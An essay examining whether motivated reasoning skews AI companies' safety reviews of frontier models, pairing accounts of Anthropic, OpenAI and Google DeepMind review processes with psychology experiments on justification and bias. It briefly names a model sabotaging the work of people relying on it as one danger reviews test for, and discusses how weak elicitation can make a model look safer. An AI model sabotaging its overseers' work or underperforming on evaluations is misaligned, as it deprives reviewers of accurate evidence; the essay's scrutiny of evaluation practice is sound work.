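# Motivated reasoning in AI safety reviews and the effect of requiring reasons before the verdict

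## How AI safety reviews reach a verdict

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish for a particular conclusion affects how they seek, weigh or interpret evidence. In an AI safety review, a company decides whether one of its AI models is safe enough to release. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, write up the results with a plan for containing the dangers, and send the file to senior people, who approve the release or hold it back. Motivated reasoning can arise in these reviews because the companies that run them also make money from the models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets the rules for reviews of its Claude models, acknowledges that work on reducing risk can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

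These reviews cover large dangers, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model that sabotages the work of people who rely on it. Each leading developer has published a framework that lists such dangers and sets a threshold for each, the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious and the company must respond in some way. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but laws in California and the European Union now partly overlap with them.

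### One review, from tests to release

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and organizations must apply to use it. The biology part of the safety review is representative of the whole.

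Anthropic uses two thresholds here. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with "CB-2" capabilities could substitute for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, placed that model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". A system card is the document a company publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results. The open question for Mythos 5.2 was therefore whether it had crossed CB-2.

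The review began with tests. In one, people worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results, which were mixed. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new. The teams also had significant trouble with the tools and the product itself, which may have been unrelated to the model's ability.

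Under the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's own subject experts use results like these to assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. This long document comes out every three to six months and covers all the company's public models and some internal ones. A model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors gets a separate analysis on release. Colleagues check the draft Risk Report for weak methods and gaps in the evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment as well. For a pilot report that Anthropic published in 2025, a separate in-house team called Alignment Stress-Testing did the internal review, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did an external one.

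The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose those directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models pose much the same danger. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about particular models on the basis of the risk assessments.

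The company concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on system cards, agreed but asked what higher number would have changed that conclusion. Mowshowitz did not accept the system card's separate conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

Three weeks later, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. The November review therefore shows how Anthropic decided on releases up to the pause, but its requirements for the next model may be different.

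### Who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) places an extra group, the Safety Advisory Group, between the staff who report on a model's capabilities and safeguards and the leaders who decide. The group consists of internal safety leaders from different parts of the company. It reviews the reports and, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, can recommend anything from approving the release to more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

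eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. Who does the testing is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which used to assess catastrophic risks. A spokesperson denied this in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

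Google DeepMind's equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework. In the 2025 versions, the thresholds are called critical capability levels. When a model reaches a level that concerns misuse, the developers build safeguards and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The model can go into general release only after a governance body inside the company finds the safety case adequate.

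At all three companies, the writers, reviewers and decision-makers mostly work for the firm that wants to sell the model. Outside assessors have a growing role but do not make the decision.

### Two kinds of verdict

A review usually concludes either that the model is below the threshold or that it is above the threshold but the safeguards are sufficient, and these two claims require different evidence.

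"Below the threshold" is a claim about what a model cannot do. A single success shows that a model can do a task, but to show that it can't, testers have to try hard to get it to succeed, fail, and then argue that a determined outsider would fail too. This effort is called elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the promises that developers' policies share. They promise it because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the omission was unlikely to have hidden much.

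The claim also needs an argument linking test scores to the threshold, and that argument can take many steps. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly the cause of a doubling in the pace of progress. No single test measures either condition. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude had not reached the threshold as it then stood. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this verdict rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Most of the relevant tests were no longer informative because the models scored near the top of them. In August the company again judged that the threshold had not been met, and SiliconANGLE quoted it as saying "we are less confident in this assessment" than before.

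A reviewer who concludes that "the safeguards are sufficient" accepts that the model is dangerous and is judging the protections around it. For a model that could help an amateur make a known weapon, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue strongly that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the model. That argument requires evidence that the filters are hard to get around reliably and for long, and that the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are hard to steal. Some of this evidence comes from testers who attack the filters and fail, and from programs that reward outsiders for finding a way through. But attackers keep learning, so a claim that safeguards are sufficient is more likely to become outdated than a claim about a fixed model's abilities.

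OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows how a review can move from judging a model's abilities to judging its safeguards. The company first thought that Astra might reach its highest level for cybersecurity, called Critical. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, 2026 after further tests, concluded that it did. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Any case for release then had to rest on the safeguards, because OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked dangerous abilities. The review reached the less convenient answer, which suggests that commercial pressure does not decide every verdict.

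Either verdict can come with a fuller argument. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is close in form to a safety case, with eight numbered claims, some split into smaller ones, and a list of ways the argument could be wrong. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents earlier, before they continue a large training run, though it treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now. Anthropic also requires its Risk Reports to explain whether the models' benefits justify the remaining risks.

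### Wanting an answer, lying and getting it wrong

Psychologists distinguish directional goals, the wish to reach a particular conclusion, from accuracy goals, the wish to reach the correct one. Most reviewers presumably have both. A reviewer can sincerely want to know whether a model is dangerous and also hope that it is not, because colleagues have worked on it for a year and the launch is next week. Another reviewer, who has warned of a danger for years, may hope to see it confirmed. A directional goal does no harm by itself, but it becomes motivated reasoning when it changes what the person does with the evidence.

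The biology exercise shows how this could happen. Low feasibility scores might mean that the model is not very capable, or that faulty tools held the teams back. A reviewer who hopes for release could accept low scores without further checks, but might have spent a week looking for faults in the exercise if the scores had been high. Each step would feel like ordinary diligence, and the write-up would contain no false statements. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic did this.

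Motivated reasoning differs from lying because the reviewer believes the verdict, whereas a liar might certify that a safety filter was on while knowing it was off. It also differs from honest error, which requires no wish for a particular verdict. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that for eleven months the filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations with the models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document in which the company disclosed the gap, Anthropic had not noticed it earlier. The company then downgraded the verdict it had given in February. On that account, the gap was a mistake, and the February reviewers believed what they wrote. The distinction between honest error and motivated reasoning is not perfectly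 sharp, since people may check less carefully for problems they would rather not find, and it is very hard for an outsider to tell whether a failure to look was motivated.

Caution can also be mistaken for bias. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that a model is over a threshold. Releasing such a model without safeguards would cause a loss of *M*, and putting needless safeguards on a harmless one would cause a loss of *F*. If the safeguards work, leaving them off has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, and adding them has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*. It is better to add them whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If *M* is 99 times *F*, that cutoff is 1 percent, so a reviewer can sensibly insist on safeguards at a probability of 5 percent while believing that the model is probably harmless. Motivated reasoning changes *p* itself, as when the wish to launch lowers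 the reviewer's estimate from 5 percent to half a percent, below the cutoff. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with cybersecurity filters that it knew would block some harmless requests, it openly described this as a wider safety margin, and anyone who thinks the margin is too wide can argue about the size of the losses. A shift in *p* is much harder to argue with, because the reviewer believes the new estimate is just what the evidence shows.

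The reasons that produced a verdict are whatever in fact moved the reviewer, which may include a test score, a deadline, or the memory that the last model caused no trouble. They may differ from the reasons given in the system card, and readers have no direct way to find out. Suppose most of the 16 employees surveyed had said that Claude could already replace a researcher. If Anthropic would then have changed its verdict, the survey was one of the reasons that produced it. If the company would instead have found some flaw in the survey and kept the verdict, the survey was only a reason offered for it. Nobody can rerun the February review with different survey answers to check, and the people involved may not know themselves. Even if the survey did not produce the verdict, the verdict could still be true, since a person can reach a true conclusion for poor reasons.

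Nobody appears to have published an experiment on AI safety reviewers. The available evidence comes mostly from judges, auditors, politicians and forensic examiners, and has to be applied to AI companies with some care. It bears on two questions. The first is whether bias depends on having a justification available. The psychologist Ziva Kunda proposed that people reach the conclusions they want only as far as they can build a reasonable-seeming case for them. If she is right, bias should have little effect on a review with clear thresholds and decisive tests, and more on one that rests on a small survey. The second question is whether reviewers would judge better if they had to write their reasons before recording a verdict, or whether the bias would only move somewhere else, such as the choice of which tests to run. Anthropic's experts already know that they will have to publish reasons,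 but the company's policy treats assessing the risk and drafting the report as a single step and does not say whether the reasons or the verdict should come first.

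## Does biased reasoning depend on being able to justify the conclusion?

Early social psychologists assumed that people believe things because they want to. In the 1970s, critics replied that people's prior expectations could explain the experimental results. For example, someone who expected to pass an exam may blame bad luck for failing because it seems the most likely cause. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, answered the critics by reviewing the experiments and describing how wishes might affect reasoning. The article proposes that biased reasoning depends on being able to justify the conclusion. This fits the results it reviews, but most of them came from experiments with other aims.

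### From a wish to a belief

Suppose a student wants to believe that she will do well at university. On Kunda's account, she can't just adopt the belief, because she also wants to be rational. Instead, she searches her memory for material to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. Her wish biases the search, so she recalls more of her past successes than of her failures, and she may work up a new theory, for example that people with her sort of personality do well in exams. People also search for rules of reasoning in this biased way. They may remember that small samples are unreliable when they dislike a study's result, but forget it when they like the result of a small study. The student will believe that she will do well if she finds enough for a decent case, and otherwise she has to accept that she may not.

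This doesn't feel odd to her, because each step is one people take when they reason honestly. She doesn't realize that she has used only part of what she knows, or that a different wish might have led her to argue for the opposite conclusion. Kunda called this the "illusion of objectivity", a term she borrowed from the psychologists Pyszczynski and Greenberg.

It is less clear how the wish starts the search. Kunda thought it might only lead people to ask whether the conclusion they want is true, after which they would recall examples that fit the question, as people ordinarily do. People who ask themselves whether they are extraverted tend to recall extraverted things they have done, even if they have no wish to be extraverted. In one experiment, they then rated themselves as more extraverted than people who had answered a question about introversion. The wish may also keep people asking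 further questions, such as whether the method is faulty or the researcher incompetent, until they find a reason to reject the unwelcome conclusion. Kunda left this open, and described the case for the account as "by no means ironclad" because most of the evidence for a biased memory search was indirect.

Later work has given the memory part only modest support. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the field, cites a meta-analysis of many experiments. People remembered welcome information better than unwelcome information, but the average effect was small and varied a lot between experiments. There is clearer evidence that people judge new information more favorably when they like what it implies. This matters more for safety reviewers, who spend much of their time judging test results in front of them.

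Kunda described where people get the case for a conclusion they want, and the psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested in a 1991 book how good that case has to be. In his account, people ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) explains why these questions so often lead to the answer people want. All but the most outlandish claims have some evidence for them, so people can usually believe what they like, and hardly any evidence is beyond criticism, so they seldom must believe what they don't like. Either standard can be reasonable. American courts, for example, use a demanding one in criminal trials and a more lenient one in civil trials. The bias comes from choosing the standard according to what one wants to believe.

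### Three versions of the constraint

Kunda's wording allows at least three versions of the claim. Kunda writes that people draw the conclusion they want "only if they can muster up the evidence necessary to support it", which means that a person with no case has no biased belief either. Kunda also writes that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", which sounds more like a limit on the size of the bias. Someone with a weak case would move slightly toward the wanted conclusion, and someone with a strong case would move further. And since the case only has to be "seemingly reasonable", perhaps feeling justified is enough, however poor the reasons are.

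Suppose a building inspector wants to pass a friend's house, and the building code becomes stricter. If bias requires only that some justification be available, the stricter code has no effect on the inspector's bias until it rules out the last excuse, and then the bias disappears. If the amount of bias depends on how strong the available justification is, each tightening of the code reduces the bias a little. If bias depends on the inspector feeling justified, the code helps only when the inspector notices that the excuses no longer work.

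To test whether biased reasoning depends on being able to justify the conclusion, experimenters have to hold constant how much people want the conclusion and vary how easy it is to justify. Most of the best-known experiments instead varied how much people wanted the conclusion.

### Experiments that varied the wish

In a study that Kunda published in 1987, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men's consumption made no difference, and neither did women's when the article described the health risks as mild. If heavy consumers were less convinced only because they already thought better of caffeine, the men should have shown the same effect, even though the claimed risk was to women.

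*Motivated Thinking*, a handbook chapter by Molden and Higgins, describes a similar experiment by Liberman and Chaiken with a similar result. The women with the most to fear were the least convinced by the research, worked hardest to find flaws in it, and found the most. Kunda would expect this of people who need a case against something before they can reject it. But neither study tested whether they need one, which would have required giving some of the women an article with few flaws.

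Peter Ditto and David Lopez looked more closely at how people search, in experiments published in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reproduces a description of one. Participants thought they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and watched for it to turn green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color, so the same result was good news for some participants and bad news for others. Molden and Higgins write that, in this line of work, Ditto and his colleagues found that people spend longer examining unfavorable evidence and think of more reasons why it might be unreliable.

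Dawson and colleagues used a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show, say, E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number. The answer is E and 7, because only those two could break the rule. People tend to overlook the 7, and only about 20 percent answer correctly.

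In the first experiment, 44 Cornell students filled in a questionnaire that sorted them by whether they had strong, changeable emotions. Each student then chose cards to test a claim that everyone in one of the two groups had died early. When the claim was about the student's own group, 46 percent chose correctly, compared with 10 percent when it was about the other group. In a second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes. Of those who tested an unflattering generalization about their own group, 52 percent chose correctly, compared with between 14 and 20 percent of those who tested a flattering one or one about other people.

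So wanting a claim to be false can make people reason better, at least when the right method is to look for exceptions. The students didn't become better at logic in general, and Dawson and colleagues doubted that the skill would carry over to a neutral puzzle. The experiments support Gilovich's idea that people test unwelcome claims by looking for reasons to reject them. They don't show what happens when people find no such reason, because the students never turned the cards over. Dawson and colleagues cited other work of their own on that question, in which people who disliked a claim examined the evidence carefully and accepted the claim if the evidence was solid.

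*The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* (2015) reports another group's version of the puzzle, which used claims in the style of political pundits and was run immediately before or after the 2012 US presidential election. The results depended on a combination of three factors, including the participant's ideology and which candidate the claim favored. The design differed too much from the original to count as a direct replication, and the result is much messier.

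### Experiments that varied the room for a justification

Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990) selected introverts and extraverts, then led some of each to believe that introversion helps people succeed and others to believe that extraversion does. Both groups rated themselves higher on the trait they thought was useful, but the extraverts always rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. In companion experiments, people who thought introversion desirable recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them faster. Older research had also found that people's views shifted only partway. People who had agreed to endorse a law limiting free speech, for instance, became less opposed to it afterwards but remained opposed.

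These results are consistent with a limit on the size of bias. They are weaker evidence about what sets that limit, since almost any theory predicts that a lifelong introvert won't suddenly claim to be extremely outgoing. Kunda acknowledged that some such results might reflect a compromise between wanting a new attitude and wanting to keep the old one.

An experiment by Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989) is more telling because it varied how much room people had for interpretation. People tend to think they are above average, more so on vague traits, such as being sensible, than on precise ones, such as punctuality. Anyone can find a definition of "sensible" that fits them, but someone who is always late would find it harder to claim to be punctual. The researchers asked people to use specific definitions of the vague traits, and Kunda describes the tendency to claim superiority as reduced.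 This again suggests that the need for justification limits the size of the bias but doesn't determine whether it occurs.

Hsee (1996), in *Elastic Justification*, distinguished justifiable factors, which the judge thinks should count, from unjustifiable ones, which the judge wants to take into account but knows should not count. The idea of elasticity is that unjustifiable factors have more influence when the justifiable ones are vague enough to be interpreted in different ways. A recruiter who likes a candidate for coming from the same town can't give that as a reason, but can decide that the candidate's mixed references are good on the whole. Molden and Higgins cite Hsee's earlier work, together with the experiment on vague traits, as evidence that people's preferences guide their thinking much more when there is uncertainty to exploit. Unlike Kunda's student, who doesn't realize that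 her wish is influencing her judgment, Hsee's recruiter knows that the hometown shouldn't matter.

Ditto and his colleagues restricted justification in another way, by keeping people too busy to construct one. Participants with a second task couldn't put extra effort into examining bad news, and they judged it much less critically. This fits Kunda's account well. If people need a case to reject bad news, and building one takes effort, then those who can't make the effort should reject less of it.

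In a related experiment with more mixed results, Ditto and his colleagues told all participants that they had tested positive for a fictitious enzyme, which some believed was harmful and others believed was good for them. Those who thought it was harmful largely dismissed the test when they heard that its false-positive rate was 10 percent. They took it only somewhat more seriously when the rate was 0.05 percent, even though a positive result at that rate is very likely to be correct unless the enzyme is very rare. Those who thought the enzyme was good for them judged the test highly valid at either rate, so people may hold the case for a welcome conclusion to a very low standard.

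The best evidence that biased reasoning depends on being able to justify the conclusion comes from two experiments that had other purposes. In one, White men who expected to date a White woman didn't rate her as more likable than did men who expected to meet her only briefly. In earlier studies, people had rated prospective dates more highly. Kunda thought these men knew too little about the woman to build a flattering impression, since they had learned little beyond her preferences in such things as food and colors. But this compares separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways too.

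In the other study, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) had supporters and opponents of capital punishment read about research on whether it deters crime. After reading the first study's results, both camps moved toward its conclusion, even when it was unwelcome. The researchers then gave them criticisms and counterarguments. After reading about one study on each side, participants were harsher about the methods of whichever study disagreed with them, and the two camps were further apart than when they started. Because everyone received the criticisms, the experiment can't show how people would have reacted without them, though participants appear to have had no objections to the unwelcome study until they were given some.

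Other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it. In a 1951 experiment, children who knew the proportion of picture cards in a pack guessed whether they would draw one. More of them expected to draw a picture card when it won a point than when it lost one, and it is hard to see how they could have justified the difference. Kunda suggested that a wish may change how people interpret the odds, so that a 60 percent chance seems "somewhat likely" to someone who wants the event and "slightly likely" to someone who doesn't. That would explain the result, but if so little counts as a justification, needing one is hardly a constraint. Hutmacher and colleagues also mention evidence of similar biases in abstract learning tasks that have nothing to do with a person's self-image, though nobody knows yet whether those biases have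 the same cause.

### Excuses for actions

David Bersoff's 1999 experiment produced the largest effect of any described here, although it measured behavior rather than belief. Bersoff overpaid participants for a task and recorded who pointed out the mistake. According to Colgate University's press release *Why good people sometimes to bad things*, 80 percent kept the extra money when he did nothing to make excuses harder to find. He then made excuses harder by making participants feel more responsible for the overpayment, linking it to harm to a particular person, or having them criticize other people for using excuses they might have used themselves. When he used these measures in combination, 17.5 percent kept the money. Participants' stated views about what was ethical were unrelated to whether they returned it.

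The measures may have caused the drop from 80 to 17.5 percent without making it harder to justify keeping the money. Someone who thinks about a particular victim may feel sorry for that person and return the money without considering excuses. Bersoff (2001), in *Why good people sometimes do bad things*, reports a follow-up study that indicated the measures had probably not changed how ethical it was to keep the money. This addresses one alternative explanation, but sympathy for the victim could still explain the drop.

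Work on consumer choice suggests that a justification doesn't need much content. Urminsky and Kivetz studied decisions in which people are torn, such as choosing between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. They added the same kind of small extra to both options. The extra was a poor reason to prefer either option because both included it, yet it made people more likely to choose the larger, later sum. Urminsky and Kivetz called this a "mere token" justification. It had an effect when people felt a strong conflict, but justifications were largely irrelevant otherwise.

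This is the clearest support for the idea that feeling justified matters more than the quality of the justification. But it concerns choices, and people may well demand better reasons for beliefs than for choices. A safety verdict is partly a belief about a model and partly a decision to sign a document, so evidence about choices and evidence about beliefs are both somewhat relevant.

### Could it just be good sense?

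People who examine unwelcome evidence more closely may be reasoning well from what they already know, although everything so far assumes that they are biased. Take a person who has no stake in coffee but is 90 percent sure, from past reading, that it is harmless. Suppose that one study in five is botched and gives a random answer, while a sound study is always right. A study that finds harm could be sound, which would mean that the person is wrong about coffee (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), or botched (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10). The probability that it is botched is therefore 0.10 / 0.18, or about 56 percent. For a study that finds no harm, the probability is 0.10 / 0.82, or about 12 percent. Even with no stake in the answer, this person has good reason to look much harder for flaws in a study that finds harm.

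Philosophers and psychologists call this a Bayesian account, after Bayes's rule for updating beliefs in light of evidence. It still requires people to adjust their beliefs to evidence they dislike. In the example, the study that finds harm should cut the person's confidence that coffee is harmless from 90 percent to 50. But the account makes motivated reasoning hard to detect, because people usually want their existing beliefs to be true. Hutmacher and colleagues regard this difficulty as one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

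The problem affects several of the experiments above. Students who expected to live long might have found it implausible that people like them die early. Earlier researchers had also found that people do somewhat better at the Wason task when they suspect that the rule is false. Even the finding that bias grows with vagueness could be explained this way, since a Bayesian also relies more on prior beliefs when new evidence is unclear.

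One reply is to assign people a wish at random, so that prior beliefs can't explain the difference. Klein and Kunda (1989) did this with a history trivia game. Everyone saw the same man get a perfect score, but some expected to have him as a partner and others expected to play against him. The future partners judged him better at history than the future opponents did. The opponents thought luck played a larger role in the game and that the average student would do well at it, which made his score less impressive. Even so, the opponents judged him better than average. This is probably the neatest demonstration of Kunda's account, because one experiment shows the effect of the wish, the convenient new beliefs that supported it, and the limit on how far it could shift people's judgments.

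Kunda (1987) also found that people think their own attributes are especially good for marriage or academic success. People with different attributes may also have had different experiences, though, which could explain this finding. *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman, 1995) addressed this weakness with three studies, in which such self-serving theories tended to appear only when people were under pressure to protect their self-esteem.

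A more recent approach is to measure beliefs and wishes separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto, who asked people whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it. The participants then rated the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, some knowing its results and some not. Both prior beliefs and wishes contributed to biased ratings. This suggests that the Bayesian account explains only part of the pattern, although the separation isn't perfect, since supporting a policy may lead a person to think it works.

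*Believe What You Will*, a doctoral dissertation by Jettinghoff (2025), challenges the Bayesian account in another way. That account is good at explaining why people doubt strong evidence against their views. In four studies, Jettinghoff found that people were also more willing to count weak information, such as an anecdote or the opinion of a single non-expert, as evidence when it favored what they preferred to believe. Whether anecdotes count as evidence at all shouldn't depend on which side they help, even if, as a Bayesian might answer, an anecdote is more credible when it fits what one already knows.

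Someone whose prior beliefs come from years of reading only sources they agree with can apply Bayes's rule perfectly and still end up badly wrong. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that experiments can't settle whether such a person is rational, because that depends on the standard of rationality used. A safety reviewer's confidence in a model may likewise rest on biased earlier reviews.

### People who know that they are biased

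In Kunda's account, people who reason toward a conclusion they want must believe they are being objective. Yet Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo have found that people sometimes knowingly endorse their own biased beliefs. They hold a belief for moral reasons, recognize that the evidence alone doesn't support it, and see nothing wrong with that. For example, someone might believe in a friend's innocence out of loyalty. Kunda's account doesn't predict this, because such people aren't trying to persuade a neutral observer.

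Jettinghoff found something similar by asking people what should guide their factual beliefs. Many approved of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals play a part alongside accuracy. Participants who approved of social and emotional influences showed a self-serving bias, while those who disapproved showed no sign of one. If bias depended on an illusion of objectivity, people who prize objectivity might be expected to show it too.

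In a final pair of experiments, Jettinghoff gave people a moral motive, and even those who said that beliefs should follow the evidence counted convenient anecdotes as evidence. These participants were more like Kunda's student, since they still seemed to want something they could call evidence, even if it was weak.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* reports research on people in professional roles, a setting closer to safety review than studies of beliefs about friends. A connection to someone with an interest in the outcome easily swayed participants' judgments, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said. An illusion of objectivity may therefore be common at work, where the job is to be impartial, and less common where people think loyalty or morality should count. Some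 safety reviewers may have moral reasons too, such as a conviction that a model will save lives or that the public has been too slow to take a danger seriously.

One could keep the constraint by counting loyalty as a justification. People would then still need a reason to believe what they want, but the reason could be moral instead of evidence. That claim is much weaker than Kunda's. It doesn't imply that better evidence will restrain people, because someone who believes in a friend out of loyalty doesn't need the evidence to be ambiguous.

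### When only one verdict is defensible

If people need a case for what they want to believe, those who are better at making one should be more biased. Hutmacher and colleagues report that the findings conflict. Some researchers have found that scientific reasoning skill and open-mindedness are associated with less bias, others that able people use their skill to defend what they already think, and still others have found no stable differences between individuals on the traits they measured. Expertise does not necessarily prevent bias, since a 2024 study found that clinical psychologists prefer information that agrees with their diagnoses.

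Hutmacher and colleagues consider the basic effect, that people judge welcome information more favorably, very robust across topics and methods, though they would like more systematic replications of the core findings. Far fewer experiments address how that effect changes when the wanted conclusion becomes harder to justify, so replication hasn't settled whether the constraint holds.

Latitude matters in the earlier inspector example. It is the range of verdicts a person could defend from the same evidence under the same rules. A code that requires wiring "in good condition" leaves a lot of latitude. If the town made the wording more precise in stages and finally replaced it with a pass-or-fail meter reading, the accounts would make different predictions about an inspector who wants to pass the house.

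| Account | What happens as latitude shrinks | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Justification is a gate | The bias persists until no defensible case for passing the house is left, and then disappears | Bias in people who have no case at all |
| Justification limits the size of bias | The bias gets smaller at each stage | Equal bias with a lot of latitude and with very little |
| Feeling justified is enough | The bias shrinks only if the inspector sees that the old excuses have stopped working | Good excuses producing much more bias than bad ones that feel just as convincing |
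| Prior beliefs explain the pattern | The reading outweighs earlier opinions of the house, for inspectors with and without a wish | A wish making a difference among people with the same prior beliefs |
| People knowingly endorse biased beliefs | An inspector who values loyalty may fail the house and go on believing that it is safe | Such beliefs collapsing once the evidence is clear |

The evidence best fits the view that the need for a justification limits the size of the bias. Precise definitions reduced people's flattering views of themselves, and the future opponents in the trivia game would not call a perfect score mediocre. A strict gate, in which people are biased only when they can justify the conclusion, fits less well with the results from children with picture cards. There may still be something like a threshold, since Hutmacher and colleagues cite evidence that people reach a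 tipping point and change their minds when contrary information is overwhelming. Prior beliefs explain some of the pattern but not the trivia game results, because chance decided which outcome each person wanted.

None of these experiments combined random assignment of the wish, several levels of latitude, and a record of both the official verdict and the private belief. It is therefore hard to know how much of the bias a precise rule removes and how much it only keeps out of the official verdict. The difference matters because an inspector who still believes that the house is safe may choose to measure only the newest sockets, and accurate readings from those would not show whether the older ones are safe.

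## How much room AI safety reviews leave for a wanted verdict

If having to justify a verdict limits how far reviewers' wishes can sway it, the bias in an AI safety review should depend on how much latitude the reviewers have. Most have a good deal, because they decide what a threshold means, how hard to test the model, whom to compare it with and how much protection is enough. Careful people could answer each of these questions differently.

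The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, is a useful source on these choices because the company described many of them openly. Critics would see fewer judgment calls at a company that published less, so a long list of Anthropic's is not evidence that its reviews are looser than anyone else's.

### What counts as crossing the line

Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 against a threshold for automated AI research, which a model reached if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". A reviewer has to decide whether "fully" covers weeks when priorities are unclear, and how much custom software the model may have around it. Anthropic took the strict view that the model would need robust competence on long tasks. The company has since replaced this threshold with the current one, which concerns its entire research staff,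 so the "not crossed" verdicts in February and August refer to different thresholds.

The frameworks that contain such thresholds also leave a lot to judgment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and it was unclear who could veto a decision.

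These scores rate written promises, and a company with loose wording may still be strict in practice. The standard is also hard to meet, since the older industries had decades to develop theirs. A company that adopted the best commitment any rival had made on every point would still have scored only 54 percent. But with loose wording, someone who wants a release seldom has to break a rule to get it.

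Anthropic also changed the threshold for a biology test in which experts used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, an average below 4.5 would have been an important sign of growing ability. After consulting experts, Anthropic lowered the figure to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the obstacles to carrying out a protocol in the physical world. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 failures, so the change did not affect the verdict. However, a later model that averaged 3 would fall below the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic's reason for the change may well be right, but a reviewer who hoped for release would also find it persuasive.

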